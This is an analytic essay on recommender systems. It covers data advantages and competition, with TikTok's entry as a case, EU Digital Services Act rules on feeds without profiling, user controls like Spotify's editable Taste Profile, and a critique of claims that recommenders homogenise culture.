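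The rival might serve the viewer better from the first film if she could take her history with her. European privacy law gives people the right to a portable copy of personal data they have provided. Regulators read this as covering a record of what someone played but not the conclusions a company drew from it. That limit may not matter much, because the conclusions are often in a form that only the company can use, like the 40-number positions in Spotify's map of songs. A rival can draw its own conclusions from the raw record if it carries the same titles and chooses to import the data.

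Forcing a company to share its data with competitors is a bigger step, and Hagiu and Wright warn in *Data-enabled learning* that it may hurt customers. Their account of competition suggests one possible reason. Companies offer low prices or free products partly because each new customer brings data, and they would have less reason to do so if rivals received the same data.

### When more data stops helping

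The Netflix study's formula for how heavily a recommender weighs its estimate of an individual's taste shows why a large lead in data may give a company only a small advantage, which a better algorithm could almost cancel. With the terms for technology and variation in taste both set to 1, the weight is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the amount of data about a title. A company with 99 units of data gives the estimate a weight of 0.99, while a company with 9 units gives it 0.90. If the smaller company's technology were four times as good, its weight would be 0.97.

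The lead matters more for obscure titles. If both companies had a thousandth as much data about some niche film, their weights would be 0.09 and 0.009, and only the larger company could do much to find the film's audience. This matters for variety, because a catalogue consists mostly of titles that few people play. Hagiu and Wright doubt that rare cases matter much when a service suggests something to watch, and they may be right about competition between companies, since few customers choose a service for how it handles one obscure film.

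Amazon's sales forecasts provide some evidence of diminishing returns from more data. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues reported in 2019 that the company's weekly forecasts for a product improved as its sales history lengthened, but by less and less. More products in the data generally made no difference. These were forecasts of total sales, though, and predicting one person's choices may take far more data.

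Hagiu and Wright also consider conditions other than diminishing returns. A lead in data lasts longer if the data stay relevant, if rivals can't buy a substitute and if they can't easily copy the improved product. The data also have to concern something customers care about. A television maker may learn a lot about what its customers watch, but people choose a television mainly for its picture and size. An entrant with a better algorithm can still win, and because it has more to learn from each new customer, it can afford to spend more on attracting customers.

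### TikTok against YouTube and Instagram

ByteDance launched TikTok outside China in 2017, when YouTube and Instagram had already been recording people's choices for years. TikTok said in an American lawsuit that it had about 55 million users in January 2018, 508 million in December 2019 and 689 million in July 2020. In September 2021 it announced that it had passed a billion monthly users. Instagram had announced a billion in June 2018, and YouTube had reported two billion in 2019.

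A huge store of data about taste therefore didn't keep a new competitor out. The pandemic can't be the main reason for TikTok's growth, since the app had already grown ninefold by the end of 2019.

TikTok was new to most of its users, but it had the help of ByteDance's money and its experience running Douyin in China. ByteDance spent about a billion dollars on advertising TikTok in 2018, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, which few new companies could afford. It also merged TikTok with Musical.ly, an app that was already popular with American teenagers.

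The format may have mattered as much. TikTok plays one short clip at a time, which the viewer either watches or swipes away, so the app gets a response to everything it shows. Most of YouTube's data came from longer videos that people had picked from a list, and it may have been a poor guide to short clips. Hagiu and Wright describe a similar case in which people expected Google's calendar and email data to give it an overwhelming advantage over x.ai, a start-up whose software arranged meetings by email. Its founder replied that Google had no relevant data, because nobody had recorded how people answer a software agent. But format can't fully explain TikTok's success, because Vine had offered six-second videos for years and closed in 2017.

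TikTok's entry is strong evidence against the idea that the company with the most data must win, but weaker evidence about a rival that offers the same kind of video as the incumbent. A new site for long videos would have to compete with YouTube's data on how people watch them, its catalogue and its relationships with the people who make them.

TikTok's success then gave it the data advantage. Hagiu and Wright use it as an example of a company that is hard to compete with because no good substitute exists for its record of users' preferences. But in 2020 Instagram and YouTube launched close copies of TikTok's format, Reels and Shorts, and YouTube reported in June 2022 that more than 1.5 billion people a month were watching Shorts. TikTok's data therefore didn't stop a rival from building a very large short-video service, though the figure doesn't show that YouTube's predictions were as good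 as TikTok's, because YouTube could put Shorts in front of its existing audience.

Competition changed what the older companies offered. Instagram and Facebook had been built around posts from accounts that people chose to follow. In July 2022 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about 15% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, and a little more on Instagram, was recommended by AI from accounts they didn't follow. He expected both shares to more than double by the end of 2023.

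TikTok's entry made individual companies look less secure, but it also spread the practice of choosing videos by predicted demand. Someone who leaves TikTok for Reels still has a recommender choosing her videos. This doesn't prove that people are locked in, because companies may have copied the feed because people liked it better than what they had before. Testing that would require giving people an easy way to compare a personalised feed with one that isn't.

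### A feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, requires very large online platforms and search engines to provide at least one option for each recommender that is "not based on profiling" (Article 38, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests.

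Article 27 applies to online platforms more widely, except those run by small companies. Platforms must state in plain language the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for changing them, as DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* explains. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time through an easily accessible control. The law firm Freshfields notes that platforms must explain the relative importance of the parameters but needn't list them all or disclose their weights. A user might learn that viewing time counts for more than likes, but not how much more.

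These rules apply much more clearly to video feeds than to film and music services. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information at its users' request and spreads it to the public. YouTube and TikTok do this with people's videos, but Netflix chooses and licenses its own catalogue, so it seems to fall outside both articles whatever its size. Spotify is a harder case, because labels supply most of its music under licence but podcasters can upload their shows. Article 38 would cover Spotify only if the part of the service that counts as a platform had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission designated it as very large. The Commission's first list, published in April 2023, included YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, but neither Netflix nor Spotify.

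Campaign groups have done much of the testing of the rules. In April 2025 the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) filed a complaint that Meta had breached both articles. That October, in a case brought by the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court found that the design of Facebook and Instagram seriously infringed users' autonomy. The ruling was provisional, made in fast-track summary proceedings. One problem was that Facebook labelled its alternative "Feeds" without explaining what it was.

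YouTube's version is harder to use, according to EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which the European digital rights network sent to Belgium's regulator in March. EDRi examined YouTube's website and apps in February and found that people could get recommendations without profiling only by switching off YouTube History and losing their record of past viewing. The account setup screens don't mention this option. EDRi wants YouTube to make the choice directly accessible, show recommendations without profiling on the landing page and stop nudging people back to profiling. These are a complainant's findings, and a regulator may disagree.

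If EDRi is right, YouTube has made it harder to switch between feeds within its own service. Someone who only wants to try the other feed for a week has to give up a useful record, and her personalised recommendations may be poor when she comes back.

### Does switching it off break the loop?

YouTube's arrangement is inconvenient, but it has one advantage over a simple button. A button could change what a person sees while the platform kept recording everything she watched. Her choices would still train the system, and if she switched back, her old feed might be more accurate than before. The EDPB (2025), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, tries to prevent this in its guidelines. It says platforms should present the options equally and should not continue to collect and process personal data for profiling while the option without profiling is active.

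Following that advice would remove one person from the feedback loop, but the system would keep learning from everyone else. If the people who leave have unusual tastes, the remaining data will represent those tastes less well, much as voice assistants learn little from the non-native speakers who stop using them.

A feed without profiling can still rely on predicted demand. A chart of the most popular videos uses no information about the individual viewer, so it appears to satisfy Article 38. But it works like Music Lab's sorted column, and Aridor and colleagues' model predicts that such a ranking would make viewing on Netflix much more concentrated. Opting out of profiling could therefore make people's viewing more alike. A list of new posts from accounts the user follows avoids this problem, but it works only where people follow accounts, and they may have found many of those accounts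 through the recommender.

The best experimental evidence on such lists comes from research on politics. Around the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months, a long time for this kind of experiment. People spent much less time on both services. On Facebook they saw more from politically moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences, but on both services they saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes didn't change significantly. The results suggest that many people find a feed without personalised ranking less engaging, but not that they are worse off with it.

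The fall in use gives companies a reason to hide the option, as EDRi argues, because less time on a service means fewer advertisements. That incentive also makes low take-up hard to interpret, since people might prefer personalised recommendations or might never have found the alternative. Articles 27 and 38 do not require platforms to publish how many people choose it. A regulator could learn more by having a platform ask a random group of new users to pick between two equally prominent feeds, then ask them again after they have tried both.

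China's rules go further in some respects. Since March 2022, companies that use recommendation algorithms there have had to offer either an option that doesn't target personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. The rules aren't limited to very large platforms or to services that host users' own material, so they can cover film and music services that the European rules don't. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags a service uses to describe them. In the Douyin experiment, people who were paid to switch off personalisation for four weeks used the app less afterwards, so the option can affect behaviour when people use it. But because they were paid, the experiment doesn't show how many people would switch it off unprompted.

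### Controls that teach the recommender

Some companies now let people correct a recommender instead of switching it off. In March 2026 Spotify announced that paying subscribers would soon be able to see and edit their Taste Profile, a summary of what they like. They would be able to type requests into a chat box, such as asking for more of a particular singer. Fewer than two in five users would get the feature, based on Spotify's figures of 751 million monthly users and 290 million paying subscribers, reported in What Hi-Fi?'s *I’m nervous that Spotify has made an AI echo chamber*.

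It should fix some mistakes. Daniel Furn, who wrote the article, connected his account to a speaker in a shared kitchen and got musical theatre recommendations for months. Spotify couldn't have learned directly from his listening data that somebody else had chosen those songs, but he could have explained that in one typed sentence.

Furn worries that people will ask only for more of what they know, and that musicians will start recording songs to fit the most common requests. This could happen, but requests could also widen what people hear. If a listener asked for drone metal, the service would play music it had no reason to predict she would like. In the sleep-reminder experiment, a brief push of that kind seems to have changed people's feeds for weeks.

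People can ask only for what they can name. The dependent viewer in the MovieLens model, who never learned her own taste, wouldn't know what to type. Someone who requested an unfamiliar style might also dislike the first few songs and cancel the request before she had heard enough to enjoy it. A better control for exploring unfamiliar styles would let her commit to hearing a little of one every week for several months and tell the system not to treat early skips as conclusive.

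Taste Profile editing adds a new kind of evidence to the loop, which may be more accurate than a log of plays, but it doesn't break the loop. It may also make leaving harder, because a listener who has spent an hour correcting her profile has more to lose by moving. Her typed requests are data she provided, so she could probably take a copy under European law, but she could use it elsewhere only if another service accepted it.

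Substack, a newsletter platform, has announced sliders that let readers ask for more or less of a topic, of audio and video, or of posts of a given length. In KJZZ's *Substack lets users take control over what they see* (2026), Ed Finn of Arizona State University said he was surprised that a platform would offer so much control. He also pointed out that such systems gather data from people's choices. A slider can give readers control and collect data about them at the same time. If it sets a fixed share of the feed, the reader makes that decision instead of the recommender. If the company treats her setting as one more clue about what she will click, the recommender can override it as soon as she starts clicking on other things.

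The political scientist José Marichal thinks people have given up unpredictability and novelty for convenience, and in the title of his book he tells readers that they "must become an algorithmic problem" (Hendrix, 2026, *How to Become an Algorithmic Problem*). Taken literally, as advice to click unpredictably, this could backfire, because it would make estimates of a person's taste less reliable, and recommenders tend to recommend hits when their estimates are unreliable.

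### Leek's case that more data makes everyone average

Lauren Leek, a data scientist at Leiden University, argues in the essay *Temperature Zero for Culture* (August 2026) that recommenders pull people towards the average however much data the systems have. Leek reasons that a system trained to minimise its squared prediction error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. When its predictions about someone are uncertain, that average is close to the average for everyone, so it recommends what most people like. People choose from what they see, and their choices make the system's predictions more confident.

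Her account of an uncertain system is correct, and it is the same popularity bias that appears in the Netflix study. But she goes on to say that more data doesn't solve the problem, and this doesn't follow. If $U$ is how much different people like a title and $D$ is what the system knows about each of them, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(U) = \operatorname{Var}\big(E[U \mid D]\big) + E\big[\operatorname{Var}(U \mid D)\big].$$

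The left-hand side is how much people's tastes differ. The first term on the right is how much the system's predictions differ from person to person, and the second is the variation it can't predict. If tastes are fixed, more informative data must raise the first term and lower the second. Suppose tastes have a variance of 1. A system that predicts a tenth of that variance makes nearly the same prediction for everyone, while one that predicts nine tenths makes very different predictions for different people. This fits what happened at Netflix, where a better recommender showed people fewer of the biggest hits.

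Leek's argument is stronger if tastes aren't fixed. She points out that if people listen to a system, it can make the world less varied and so become an excellent predictor, even if it wasn't right at first. The variance on the left would then shrink too, and better data about people's current tastes wouldn't bring back the tastes they had lost. But this argument needs evidence that recommendations make tastes more alike, which can't come from the loss function.

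Leek's London data concern a different kind of allocation, the choice of sites for food outlets. She mapped 18,000 outlets onto the city's 640 high streets and compared the streets' mixes of cuisines. On average, two streets had almost half their mix in common. Streets with the fewest chains were the most distinctive. Leek links this pattern to the software that companies such as the bakery chain Gail's use to choose new sites. The software predicts where a branch will succeed from where earlier ones did.

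She describes about sixty thousand pairs of streets, but 640 streets would make more than 200,000 pairs, so the comparison seems to cover only about 350 streets. A bigger limitation is that it describes one moment. Leek told Reyburn, in *Why does culture feel so monotonous?*, that the London street where they met "used to be culturally diverse", but a single map can't show that the street changed, or that prediction software changed it. Chains were opening similar branches long before they had such software. A fairer test would compare streets before and after individual chains adopted it.

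Leek wants regulators to act, but she has also built an alternative ranking. Her earlier study of Google Maps found that its ranking favours places that people already recognise and interact with, so new restaurants without reviews struggle to attract the customers who would write them. According to Hackaday's *Google Maps Killed The Restaurant Star* (2026), her public dashboard uses machine learning to pick out London restaurants that deserve more attention than they get on Google Maps. This sends some diners to places they would have missed, and their reviews could weaken the feedback loop in Google's ranking without Google's permission. But if the dashboard judges restaurants partly by their existing reviews, it can't do much for those that have none.

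Outsiders can build such a ranking for restaurants because the reviews are public and anyone can walk into any restaurant. Outsiders who ranked Netflix's films would lack its viewing data and couldn't put their ranking on its homepage. In *Artificial Intelligence, Music Recommendation, and the Curation of Culture*, Born and Morris discuss regulation that would give listeners and artists more control and open music platforms to auditing. An auditor with access to Spotify's data could check whether an edited Taste Profile or a feed without profiling changes what people choose.
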